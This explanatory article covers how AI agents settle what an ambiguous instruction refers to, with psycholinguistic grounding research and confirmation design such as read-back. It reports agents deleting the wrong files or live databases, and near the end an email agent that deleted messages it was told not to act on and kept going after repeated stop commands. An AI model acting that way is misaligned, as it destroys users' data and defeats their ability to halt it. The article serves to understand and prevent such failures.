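# Confirming ambiguous instructions given to AI agents: how referents are resolved and how read-back catches errors

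## Instructions that fit more than one thing

The words of an instruction can fit more things than the speaker had in mind. Air traffic controllers and surgeons have routines for catching the mix-ups this causes. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. Before an agent deletes, sends or changes anything, it has to decide which file, account or machine the user means, and it can get this wrong. It can ask the user which one they mean, or it can state its choice and give the user a chance to object before it acts.

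Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old customer backup", but the storage holds two customer backups. One, "customers-backup-2025", is older. The other, "customers-old-backup", dates from last week and is the only complete copy.

The phrase "old customer backup" fits both files. The older one is customers-backup-2025, but the name customers-old-backup matches the user's phrase almost word for word. An engineer could reasonably have chosen that name for a copy of the old customer system made just before replacing it. If the user means the 2025 file, deleting it frees some disk space, but an agent that deletes the other file destroys the only complete copy. The agent then reports that it has deleted the old customer backup, so the user has no reason to suspect a mistake.

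The *referent* of a phrase is the particular thing, place, person or procedure that the speaker means by it, here customers-backup-2025. A *candidate* is anything in the situation that the phrase could fit, and an instruction is *ambiguous* when more than one candidate remains. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses C(m, S) for the set of items that a phrase m could still plausibly refer to, given the current state of the environment S, once the agent has taken into account the rest of the instruction and whatever it can look up about each item. The phrase is ambiguous when the set has more than one member, written |C(m, S)| > 1, and in the case of the backups it has two.

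The result depends mostly on what counts as "plausible", which the formula cannot determine. Someone who thinks nobody would call a week-old file old would say that the set has one member and the instruction is fine. Somebody has to judge, and the agent and the user may judge differently.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the situation as well as the wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that uses the same instruction, "place the spiral piece", with different boards. On one board, the right piece is the only one of its shape family. Another board happens to have a couple of similar pieces, and on the last, the experimenters have added five look-alikes of the same shape family and thickness. A user who says "the backup" when the storage holds several may be in a similar position. If there was only one when the user last looked,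 the phrase was clear then, and rereading it now would not reveal the problem. The word "the" hints that the user believed there was only one, since English speakers mostly use it before a singular noun when they assume only one thing fits.

If the user and the agent had discussed the 2025 file a minute earlier, "the old customer backup" would have been enough to identify it. The file would have been part of their *common ground*, which is what both parties know and know that they both know. Separate knowledge of the file does not help much, because the user must also be able to count on the agent to connect the phrase with it. People build common ground through *grounding*, the exchange by which two parties satisfy themselves that the listener has understood an utterance well enough for their current purpose.

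### Wrong target, wrong object, wrong procedure

Software teams usually keep a test copy of their system, called staging, alongside production, the live system that customers use. Suppose a developer asks an agent to empty the orders table, meaning the one in staging, and the agent empties the one in production. This is a wrong target error, in which the agent acts in the wrong system or place. The backups are an example of the wrong object, where the agent works in the right place but picks the wrong one of two similar files. With the wrong procedure, the agent has the right item but does the wrong thing to it. For example, a user asks it to clear away last year's invoices, expecting it to archive them, and it deletes them.

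Published classifications tend to make one distinction, between the object and the action. Babu and Indukuri distinguish choosing the wrong tool (deleting a meeting instead of rescheduling it) from using the right tool on the wrong item (rescheduling the wrong meeting). *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) makes a similar distinction for instructions to agents in three-dimensional scenes. "The cup" is referentially ambiguous when several cups are in view. "Deal with the cup" is ambiguous in execution even when there is only one, because it could mean setting the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away.

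Separating the target from the object is also useful, because different details distinguish the candidates for each. The two backups differ in name, date and contents. The two orders tables have the same name, the same columns and quite possibly similar rows, since staging is meant to resemble production. An agent that describes the table in detail but omits which system it is in does not help the developer tell the two tables apart.

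Agents can also make such errors when the instruction is clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public complaints about coding agents, including one about an agent that deleted files its user had asked it to archive. There was no second reading of "archive" to ask about, but if the agent had first said what it was about to do, the user could have had a chance to stop it.

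### Omitted details and unwise orders

"Back up the customer database" leaves out where the copy should go. The user may have no location in mind, and the agent can often use a sensible default. But a user who writes "the old customer backup" has one file in mind and believes the phrase identifies it, so choosing a file by default means guessing which one the user meant.

Researchers do not use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" consistently. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) call a request semantically ambiguous when it has several valid interpretations, and underspecified when it lacks information that the task requires. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* instead counts insufficient information as one source of ambiguity. Some instructions are borderline. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots, classifies "Put it where it belongs" as underspecified intent, though "it"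 also has several candidate referents. The same benchmark includes an instruction with no candidates, an order to pick up the red mug from a table with no red mug on it. The useful reply in that case is to report that there is no red mug on the table.

An instruction can also be clear and still be a bad idea. "Delete customers-old-backup" matches exactly one file in the storage, but carrying it out destroys the only complete copy. The user needs a warning rather than a question about which file they mean. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of whether agents hold back when they should, puts high-stakes requests in a separate category from missing parameters and ambiguous actions. In *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents can request a missing value, list the options when a phrase is ambiguous, or ask for a yes or no before a risky operation.

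A confirmation question that doesn't name the file can fail to catch a mistake about which file the user meant. Suppose the agent has settled on customers-old-backup and asks, "This deletion is permanent. Continue?" The user, thinking of the 2025 file, answers yes because they want that file permanently deleted. The agent then deletes customers-old-backup, even though the warning was accurate and the user read it properly.

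### Why wrong guesses cost more when software acts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight and can use tools, interact with its environment and adapt as it performs complex tasks. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much work the system does between the points at which a person is involved. The second view is more useful for confirming instructions, because a question to the user adds a point at which a person is involved.

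Zhong and colleagues describe an agent built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor or a database. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. A session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

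For the backups, the agent's first call might list the contents of the storage and return both names. The next call, the deletion, needs one exact name. Because the call to delete customers-old-backup is precise, a person who later reads it in a log cannot tell from the call alone that the agent guessed which backup to delete.

When a chatbot can only answer questions, the user can correct a misunderstanding with one more message. If the user asks how large the old customer backup is and the chatbot describes the wrong file, the user can notice last week's date and write "no, the other one". If an agent has already deleted the wrong file, that reply alone won't bring it back. Wang and colleagues write that an action can be undone only if whatever the undoing requires still exists and is within reach, and agents have already deleted live databases along with their backups. The *International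 AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people have fewer chances to step in when a system acts than when it produces text for them to review.

How much harm a wrong guess does depends on the tool. Opening the wrong backup wastes a few seconds, but deleting it may lose the data for good. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot itself act. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, verify a condition or change the state of the environment. Babu and Indukuri rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending, sharing and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical.

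The grading is rough, though. Deleting something from a store with a recycle bin can be less serious than emailing the wrong person, even though email is one step lower on that scale. Zhong and colleagues observe that leaking a credential, such as a password, cannot be undone.

### From the phrase to the deletion

An agent carries out an instruction in four stages: it finds the possible referents, chooses one or asks the user which they meant, checks the choice with the user, and acts.

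To find the candidates, the agent lists the storage, searches by name and looks at dates. If it searches only one folder, and that folder holds only customers-old-backup, it finds a single match and no sign that there may be others elsewhere. Bao and colleagues note that operating systems and databases let an agent run exploratory commands and compare the instruction with what is there, whereas an outside service shows the agent only what its interface returns. Two backups in one storage are therefore easy to discover, but two accounts with the same name at an outside company may not be.

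When an instruction fits more than one thing, the agent either chooses one or asks a *clarifying question*, which is a question the receiver of an instruction asks to narrow the candidates before choosing. Babu and Indukuri recommend including the difference that matters in the question. For an instruction to email Alex, their example question names two people called Alex and their teams, instead of asking which Alex the user means. For the backups, the agent could ask, "Do you mean customers-backup-2025, from last year, or customers-old-backup, from last week?" A user who didn't know there were two files learns it from the question.

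An agent can check its choice with a *read-back*, in which the receiver of an instruction states what it has understood before acting, so that the sender can correct it. In the *hear-back*, the sender compares that statement with what they meant. For example, the agent writes, "I am going to delete customers-old-backup, made last week," and the user ideally notices "last week" and objects. Aviation has rules for both steps. ANAC's *readback*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation authority, quotes the international definition, in which the receiving station repeats the message so that the sender can confirm correct reception. It also quotes the controller's duty to listen to the repetition and correct errors immediately. A user at a keyboard has no such duty and may not be paying attention.

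Babu and Indukuri's procedure does not include a read-back. It retrieves candidates, scores them, asks the user when the result is unclear, and otherwise acts. It therefore misses cases where the agent is confident but wrong. An agent that has found only one file, or has given far too much weight to a matching name, will not ask, so a read-back is the user's only chance to catch the mistake before the agent acts. The drawback is that a read-back also interrupts the user when the agent has the right file.

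Many agent products have an *approval prompt*, which lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action. It can serve as a read-back if it describes the file in terms the user recognises, but it may show only a command and two buttons. Either way, the prompt is a request for permission, and the user may grant it because the task is familiar or the command looks harmless, without checking that the file on the screen is the one they meant.

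The agent's action has to match what the user confirmed. If the user agrees to the deletion of customers-backup-2025 and the agent issues a command to delete every file whose name begins with "customers-", it deletes both backups even though the user agreed to delete only one. The agent can also delete the wrong file if another program renames or replaces a file between the user's confirmation and the deletion. An agent can guard against that by looking the file up again immediately before deleting it, and by tying the confirmation to something that stays the same when the file is renamed, such as a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents.

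## How people agree on what a phrase refers to

A user who types "the old customer backup" usually assumes they have identified the file. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists long described reference in conversation the same way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, call this the literary model because it treats speakers as if they were writing to distant readers. In this model, the speaker says a noun phrase that should pick out one thing, given what the two people both know. The act of referring begins and ends with that phrase, and the listener has no influence on it.

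In real conversations, the listener may help clarify or complete a reference. In one exchange that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss, a visitor says they are staying until Monday. The other person, unsure which Monday, asks if that means a week from tomorrow, and the visitor says yes. In another, a speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" and the listener supplies "tentworms". The literary model doesn't account for this second exchange, because the listener produced the noun phrase.

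### Offering a phrase and accepting it

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model, a reference has to be presented and then accepted. The speaker presents a noun phrase, such as "the dog that just barked". The listener can accept it openly, with a nod or a "right", or silently, by letting the conversation move on. A listener who can't accept it might ask "Which one?" or object that the thing is a toy, not a dog.

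The speaker or the listener then has to change the original phrase, x. In a *repair*, the speaker corrects a slip, as when a student in their experiment said that a figure's legs pointed left and then changed it to right. In an *expansion*, either person adds a detail, y, and the two end up accepting x + y. In a *replacement*, the listener drops x and offers a different description, z. The cycle repeats until both people accept the phrase.

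Silent acceptance is weak evidence that the listener has understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who moves on may be mistaken or pretending. Listeners are under some pressure to pretend, because a speaker who says "I just found the keys" implies that "the keys" should be enough to identify them, and asking which keys risks offending the speaker or looking slow. An AI agent that carries out a deletion without first checking what the user meant has silently accepted the user's phrase, and the user learns only that the agent found something to delete.

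### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested the model on eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat with an opaque screen between them and had identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram figure, a black silhouette built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with new orders each time.

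These figures have no standard names, so the pairs had to invent descriptions. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the next round this became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and by the last round it was just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

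Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote another pair from that experiment. In the first round, the director described someone who seemed to be climbing stairs, with one foot well above the other, and the matcher asked about a slanted diamond on the right. The exchange took 54 words and six turns. By the third round, the figure was "the person climbing the stairs" and the exchange took 11 words. In the sixth, "stair climber" was enough, and the exchange took four words, including the director's "um" and the matcher's "okay".

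By the sixth round, the pairs had agreed on names that worked however many cards were left. Directors used fewer words towards the end of a round, when there were fewer cards to tell apart, but this drop shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth. If having fewer cards were the whole explanation, the drop would have stayed equally steep, because the cards ran out just as fast in the sixth round as in the first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite research from the 1960s in which speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could talk back.

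After the first round, 90 percent of references relied only on lasting properties, such as a figure's shape, and 2 percent relied only on passing ones, such as the figure's position in the previous round. "Old" is closer to a passing property when it describes a backup, because a file can become the old one overnight without anything about it changing.

A phrase like "stair climber" is specific to the people who worked out its meaning together. In the 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had the director do six rounds with one matcher and then start again with a second. They varied where the second matcher was during the first conversation, with eight groups of three students in each arrangement.

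| Second matcher during the first conversation | Time for their own first round | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director and saw the figures | 70 seconds | 15 |
| Watched from the next room and saw the figures | 128 seconds | 23 |
| Sat in the same room, heard everything, couldn't see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 196 seconds | 30 |

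Matchers who heard the whole conversation but couldn't see the figures were about as slow as complete newcomers, and directors used even more words with them. The matchers in the next room had the same information as the ones beside the director, and the director knew it, but they took nearly twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that taking part in a conversation, even silently, gives people better grounds for assuming that they share its terms. An agent that has a transcript of two colleagues discussing "the old backup", but can't see the storage they were discussing, seems to be in much the same position as the matchers who couldn't see the figures.

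### How much evidence is enough

How carefully people check that a phrase has been understood depends on their purpose. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a *grounding criterion*: both people should believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of someone explaining where they live. A guest who has to find the house needs to understand the explanation properly, while someone making small talk at a party can miss most of it.

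The two people also try to keep their total work down, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. This explains why speakers so often offer a rough phrase, since finding a perfect description can take longer than saying something approximate and letting the other person ask. That is sensible if the other person will ask, but a user who types three or four words to an agent may be relying on a clarifying question that the agent doesn't ask.

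To know whether they have reached the criterion, speakers look for positive signs of understanding and don't just wait for complaints. Clark and Brennan describe the most common signs. A listener can acknowledge what they heard (with an "uh huh" or a nod), keep paying attention (for instance, by looking at the speaker), or make a relevant next move (such as answering the question). As an example of a misunderstanding, they cite a comedy routine in which Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. She can tell from his answer that he misunderstood, so she rephrases the question.

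That only works if the misunderstanding leads to a strange reply. In the backup example, "I have deleted the old customer backup" is a relevant reply whichever file the agent deleted.

### Checking the object and checking the words

When a mistake would matter, people confirm their understanding with more than a nod. Clark and Brennan distinguish techniques for confirming what a phrase refers to from techniques for confirming its exact wording. This distinction is useful for designing a read-back.

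In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", and the listener asks, "Joe Wright you mean?" The speaker laughs and says yes. The listener has given an *alternative description*, which identifies the referent by different properties from those the speaker used. To give the name, the listener had to work out who the man was. If they had been thinking of someone else, they would have said a different name, and the speaker could have corrected them. If the listener had only repeated the phrase, the speaker could not have told which young gentleman they had in mind.

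There are other ways to establish what a phrase refers to. A listener can point, as when someone looking at a photograph of flowers touches one and asks, "You mean this one?" Speakers can also give an instruction in *installments*. An expert explaining how to assemble a pump says "Take the spout", describes it as the little one like the end of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before explaining where it goes. In a *trial reference*, speakers say a name they are unsure of with a questioning tone and pause. One speaker tries "a man called Annegra?" and the listener replies, "Yeah, Allegra." The listener knew who the man was despite the wrong name, and corrected it.

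When the exact wording matters, the listener can repeat the speaker's own words, which is called *verbatim repetition*. In another of Clark and Brennan's recordings, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place. The other speaker says "Forty-one", and the man corrects him with "Nine. nine". The other speaker then says "Forty-nine, Skipton Place", and the man goes on to the postal district, W one. The first repetition exposed the mishearing, and the second showed that the correction had been heard. If the listener had instead offered an alternative description, such as "oh, the street by the station", the man could have agreed while the wrong house number was recorded.

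Customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number they had just heard more than 70 percent of the time, according to research that Clark and Brennan cite. People also spell words out, as one caller did when he gave his surname as Persian-Omo, explaining "Persian like the carpet" and "Omo like the detergent, O M O".

Spelling out a name doesn't help much if the listener only says "OK". *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes a man named Y. Bassok booking a ticket by phone. The travel agent asked for his first initial, he said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised she had heard "why", so he told her that Y was his initial and spelled his surname letter by letter. The agent said OK but issued the ticket to Y. Bass. She had apparently heard the final O and K as "OK". If she had read the spelling back, he would have heard that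 two letters were missing.

Clark and Brennan also list the states a listener can be in, from not noticing that anyone spoke, through noticing and hearing correctly, to understanding what the speaker meant. Verbatim repetition is good evidence that the listener heard correctly but much weaker evidence that they understood, since anyone can repeat a phrase while thinking of the wrong thing. The read-back that pilots give over the radio is largely verbatim repetition.

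For the backups, asking "You want me to delete the old customer backup, correct?" is nearly useless, because the user will say yes to their own words. If the agent asks "You mean the copy made last week?", the user can disagree with the new description. But the user has to be able to judge that description. "Joe Wright" worked because the speaker knew the man's name, but most users couldn't identify a backup by its checksum. The description also has to mention something that differs between the candidates, as with the two orders tables.

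### Why speakers don't see the problem

All of this depends on someone suspecting that the phrase might be unclear. Speakers are not good at that, even when an experimenter has warned them. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to convey one particular meaning by saying ambiguous sentences, then judge whether the listener had understood it.

The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reports that the study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 sentences. Twelve sentences had ambiguous grammar, like "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word, such as "banks". After each sentence, the speaker turned away so that they could not tell from the listener's face whether they had been understood. Speakers believed that listeners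 had understood 72 percent of the time, but listeners had actually understood 61 percent of the time.

The 11-point difference understates how often speakers were wrong, because they erred in both directions and the errors partly cancel out. Schonwlad's account for the university, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, puts one error at 46 percent and the other at 12 percent. Both accounts describe the 46 percent as the share of failures among the sentences that speakers thought had been understood, but this doesn't fit the other numbers. It does fit if speakers missed 46 percent of the misunderstandings and wrongly doubted 12 percent of the successes. Out of 100 sentences, they would then have thought that about 18 of the 39 failures and 54 of the 61 successes had been understood, which adds up to the reported 72.

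Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people who knew the intended meanings. These overhearers thought the listeners had understood 56 percent of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Knowing the intended meaning therefore can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar and Henly suggest that speakers rely too much on the cues they add, such as a pause or a stressed word. Keysar also told the newspaper that the effort of speaking may make people worse at judging how they come across.

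The listeners' confidence was no better a guide, since they were as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* reports a larger version of the experiment, with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers and phrases that each had four possible meanings. Listeners chose the right meaning 44 percent of the time, but listeners thought they had done so 85 percent of the time and speakers thought they had 70 percent of the time. Both people thought they had succeeded on 61 percent of the phrases, but in about half of those cases they were both wrong and neither would have had a reason to ask a question.

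In these experiments, speakers said sentences they had been given and listeners couldn't reply, so the results probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary conversation, where a confused listener can speak up. The experiments are closer to the case where an agent carries out a typed instruction without replying.

### Whose view the listener starts from

A listener may be able to see possible referents that the speaker can't. In principle, the listener can use common ground to rule these out, because a speaker can't be referring to something they don't know exists. Psychologists disagree about how well people do this.

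In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) put a set of 16 slots between a participant and a director, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The participant could see into every slot, but some were closed at the back, so the director could not see into those. One arrangement had three candles, with the smallest in a closed slot. The director asked the participant to move "the small candle", which had to mean the smaller of the two candles that both could see.

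The participants' eyes often went to the hidden candle first. They reached for the hidden object in 23 percent of such trials, and usually picked it up and moved it. When the closed slot held something irrelevant, like a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. Keysar and colleagues worried that people might not have realised what the director could see, so in a second experiment 40 new participants hid the objects themselves. They still reached for the hidden object 20 percent of the time.

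Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret a phrase from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct the mistake. They leave open whether common ground has no influence at first or only a partial one. But the design favoured mistakes, because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three and so fitted the words better than the right candle did for anyone who forgot about the director.

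The replies came largely from a group around Michael Tanenhaus, although the group's early results supported the other side. Hanna, Trueswell and colleagues (1997), in *Consulting Common Ground During Referential Interpretation*, had participants place a secret shape on a board. Participants often glanced at it when the speaker mentioned a matching shape. The preliminary conclusion was that common ground is available quickly but doesn't restrict the first interpretation. The group's position had changed by the time of the full experiments. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, used a hidden object identical to the shared one, so the speaker's words fitted both equally well. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one. In a second experiment,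 the speaker had false information about an object, and listeners could use the speaker's mistaken view to find the target quickly.

More looks at the shared object don't quite settle whether common ground affects how listeners interpret the words themselves. Keysar and colleagues had also seen people favour shared objects in the seconds before the crucial instruction. They took this as preparation that broke down once people heard the phrase, because people then searched the hidden objects as well.

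Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, tested for that effect using the word "small". Suppose the listener can see a large and a small duck, and a large and a small box. When the speaker begins "the small...", they could mean either the small duck or the small box. But if the speaker can't see the large box, they have no reason to call the other box small, so the listener can already guess that they mean the duck. Listeners did look at the duck sooner in that case, which is good evidence that common ground has an early effect, at least when the listener simply knows more than the speaker.

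*Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the speaker and listener have incompatible pictures of the scene. The speaker studies a screen, prepares a description and looks away. One object then changes while only the listener is watching. For example, the speaker saw two bones of different sizes, a large envelope and a raincloud, but the raincloud then became a small envelope. When the speaker says "the large bone", the word "large" would have been enough to identify the bone on the old screen, because only the bones came in two sizes. On the new screen there are also two sizes of envelope, so "large" could refer to the large envelope as well.

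Listeners settled on the target early only when both the old screen and the new one allowed it. In the second experiment, with 32 listeners, they took 963 milliseconds on average to respond in that case, and 1,034 when neither screen allowed it. When only one screen allowed it, they took 1,075 or 1,088, so they were slower with conflicting screens than with no early clue. Neither side of the older dispute would have predicted exactly this result. Listeners still clicked on the right picture 99.9 percent of the time.

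They had watched the change and knew exactly what the speaker had missed, an advantage that an agent often lacks. An agent that lists stored files and finds customers-old-backup can see when the file was made, but it usually can't tell whether the user knows the file exists.

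## What is lost when the two parties do not see the same scene

People talking in the same room can hear a hesitation, follow each other's hands and notice when someone picks up the wrong thing. A person typing to an AI agent can do very little of this. Clark and Brennan list eight "constraints", or properties that a medium of communication may have. Face-to-face conversation has all of them except reviewability and revisability, which are the only two that letters and email have. Their seven media don't include AI agents, so the last column of this table is extrapolated from their definitions.

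| Constraint | Meaning | A person typing to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both share the same surroundings and can see and hear what the other is doing | Absent. The agent works among files and systems that the user may not have open |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Absent. The agent can't see the user frown |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking, with timing and intonation | Absent. "The old backup" looks the same whether the user is certain or unsure |
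| Cotemporality | A message arrives at roughly the time the sender produces it | Present while the user watches, absent if they read the agent's messages an hour later |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Partial. The user can type while the agent works, but the agent may not read the message until it finishes a step |
| Sequentiality | Turns can't get out of order | Partial. A user's "yes" may arrive after the agent has moved on to something else |
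| Reviewability | They can go back over earlier messages | Present for the user, but the agent may have only a summary |
| Revisability | They can revise a message before sending it | Present for messages, but often absent for the agent's actions |

At best, typing to an agent resembles what Clark and Brennan call keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people type to each other live. If the user walks away, it becomes more like email, and misunderstandings are harder to fix. People use fewer words when typing than when speaking because typing takes more effort. Clark and Brennan still expect email writers to take more care before sending, because getting corrections from the other person is slow. A user who types "delete the old customer backup" and goes to lunch has written as briefly as in a live chat, but any correction will be as slow as in email.

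### Talking without seeing

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what happens when speakers can't see what their listeners are doing. They put 76 Stanford students into pairs. One student, the director, had a finished Lego model that only they could see, and told the other, the builder, how to make a copy from loose blocks. Each pair made ten models of six to eight blocks, which the experimenters had designed not to look like bridges, animals or anything else that is easy to name.

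For 14 of the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. Another 14 pairs had no barrier. The last ten directors taped their instructions, and their builders worked from the tape later, pausing and rewinding it as often as they liked.

| | Director saw the blocks | Director could talk but not see | Director recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
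| Models with an error | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 | 39 of 100 |

Pairs who could talk but not see were almost as accurate as those who could do both, but they took twice as long and used 450 words per model instead of 213. Much of the extra work was checking. For one model, Clark and Krych timed how long pairs spent confirming that a block was in the right place after the builder had placed it. This took 21 percent of the time when the director couldn't see the blocks and 5 percent when the director could.

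When the director could see the builder's workspace, the builder would often hold a block over a spot, in effect asking if it went there, and the director could answer in about half a second. One builder tried four positions in roughly four seconds, and the director rejected each wrong one as it came. Behind the barrier, builders had to ask in words, for example whether the director meant the blocks closest to the green one. Whether the two could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

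Directors who could see the blocks could also tell when a builder acknowledged an instruction without understanding it. One director told her builder to take the green piece, and the builder said "m-hm" but didn't reach for it. The director noticed and repeated the description, but on the telephone she would have taken the "m-hm" to mean that the builder understood.

Pairs who used recorded instructions did much worse, even though nobody was in a hurry and directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking. The most accurate of these pairs only matched the least accurate pair that talked through the barrier. The builder with the worst recording got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same recording to someone else, that person got nine wrong. The problem was mainly that the instructions were inadequate, and the directors had no way of knowing this.

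The comparison slightly favors the talking pairs, because the experimenter showed them any mistakes after each model, whereas the directors on tape finished all ten without learning how a builder had fared. Clark and Krych also point out that readers understand novelists and reporters, who get no immediate feedback but have learned to revise. A carefully edited prompt may therefore do better than a spontaneous recording. Even so, the experiment suggests that two-way talk can replace sight, though less efficiently, and that one-way instruction can't. An agent that can ask questions is like the builder behind the barrier, while one that works from a single prompt without asking is closer to the builder with the tape, although it can also search the files for clues.

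### Sharing a view of the work

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, studied the effect of a shared view of the work, without gestures or faces. Twelve pairs of students at Carnegie Mellon University solved puzzles on linked computers. The helper could see the finished puzzle and told the worker which four coloured pieces to use and where to put them. In some rounds the helper also saw the worker's puzzle as it took shape. In others the helper saw it three seconds late, or not at all.

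Pairs took 52.3 seconds per puzzle with the immediate view, 69.6 seconds with the delayed view and 76.7 seconds with no view. The delayed view saved some words, but Gergle and colleagues conclude that the delay eliminated the benefit in speed.

The shared view helped most when the pieces changed colour about every five seconds, so a red piece might be orange by the time the worker reached for it. It helped less when the colours stayed the same and a word like "red" was enough. In a text-only exchange, a fixed name such as customers-backup-2025 should therefore be safer than "the old backup", which can later refer to a different file. Stored files usually change more slowly than those colours, but a user who last looked at the storage a month ago has a far more outdated view than the helpers did.

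The workers' own view was the same in every round, but they changed what they said depending on what the helper could see. When the helper could see the work, a worker could place a piece and ask "Like that?" When the helper couldn't, workers described where they had put the piece and stated more often whether they had understood. An agent working out of the user's sight has the same reason to describe what it has found. But people can wrongly believe they have understood, as Gergle and colleagues note, so a report is weaker evidence than a view of the piece.

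### Both sides are missing something

In the Lego experiment, the director knew what the finished model should look like and the builder could see the loose blocks. Users and agents similarly have different information. The agent can see two customer backups in storage, with their dates and sizes. The user knows why they want to free up space, and may know that a colleague made a special copy before replacing the old customer system. But unlike the director and builder, who knew what the barrier hid, a user and an agent may not know what the other is missing.

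*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) applies Clark and Brennan's account of grounding to this problem. The user has to convey what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time. The agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do and what it is doing. Afterwards, it has to report whether it reached the goal and whether it changed anything else.

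Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a bug in a program. The agent may not realise that the fix has to work with older versions of the software, and the user may not realise that the agent has removed an unrelated function. They argue that users need a way to verify what the agent took their requirements to mean, because it can misunderstand or ignore even stated requirements. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) argues that current language models support this kind of checking and repair only weakly, partly because they tend to assume common ground instead of building it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people and models worked together better once the models did more to build common ground.

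Neither side knows everything it needs to ask about. A user who has never heard of customers-old-backup won't ask about it, and an agent that knows nothing of the old customer system has no reason to ask whether a copy of it matters. The agent is probably better placed to start, since it can list the two files in one line, while the user would have to guess which parts of the company's history are relevant.

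The gap between what the user and the agent see tends to widen as a task goes on. After an hour, an agent may have read hundreds of files and renamed or moved some of them, while the user still pictures them as they were at the start. The agent may also have lost part of what the user told it.

### When the agent loses the earlier conversation

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a session approaches the limit, the software running the model usually asks it to summarise the work so far, then removes the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The user can still scroll up and read the original messages, so the user and the model no longer have the same record of what they agreed.

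In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, blamed compaction when an agent deleted her emails. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a user's email, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

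Yue said that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her own account, and she wasn't sure of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post about another possible cause, that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out yet.

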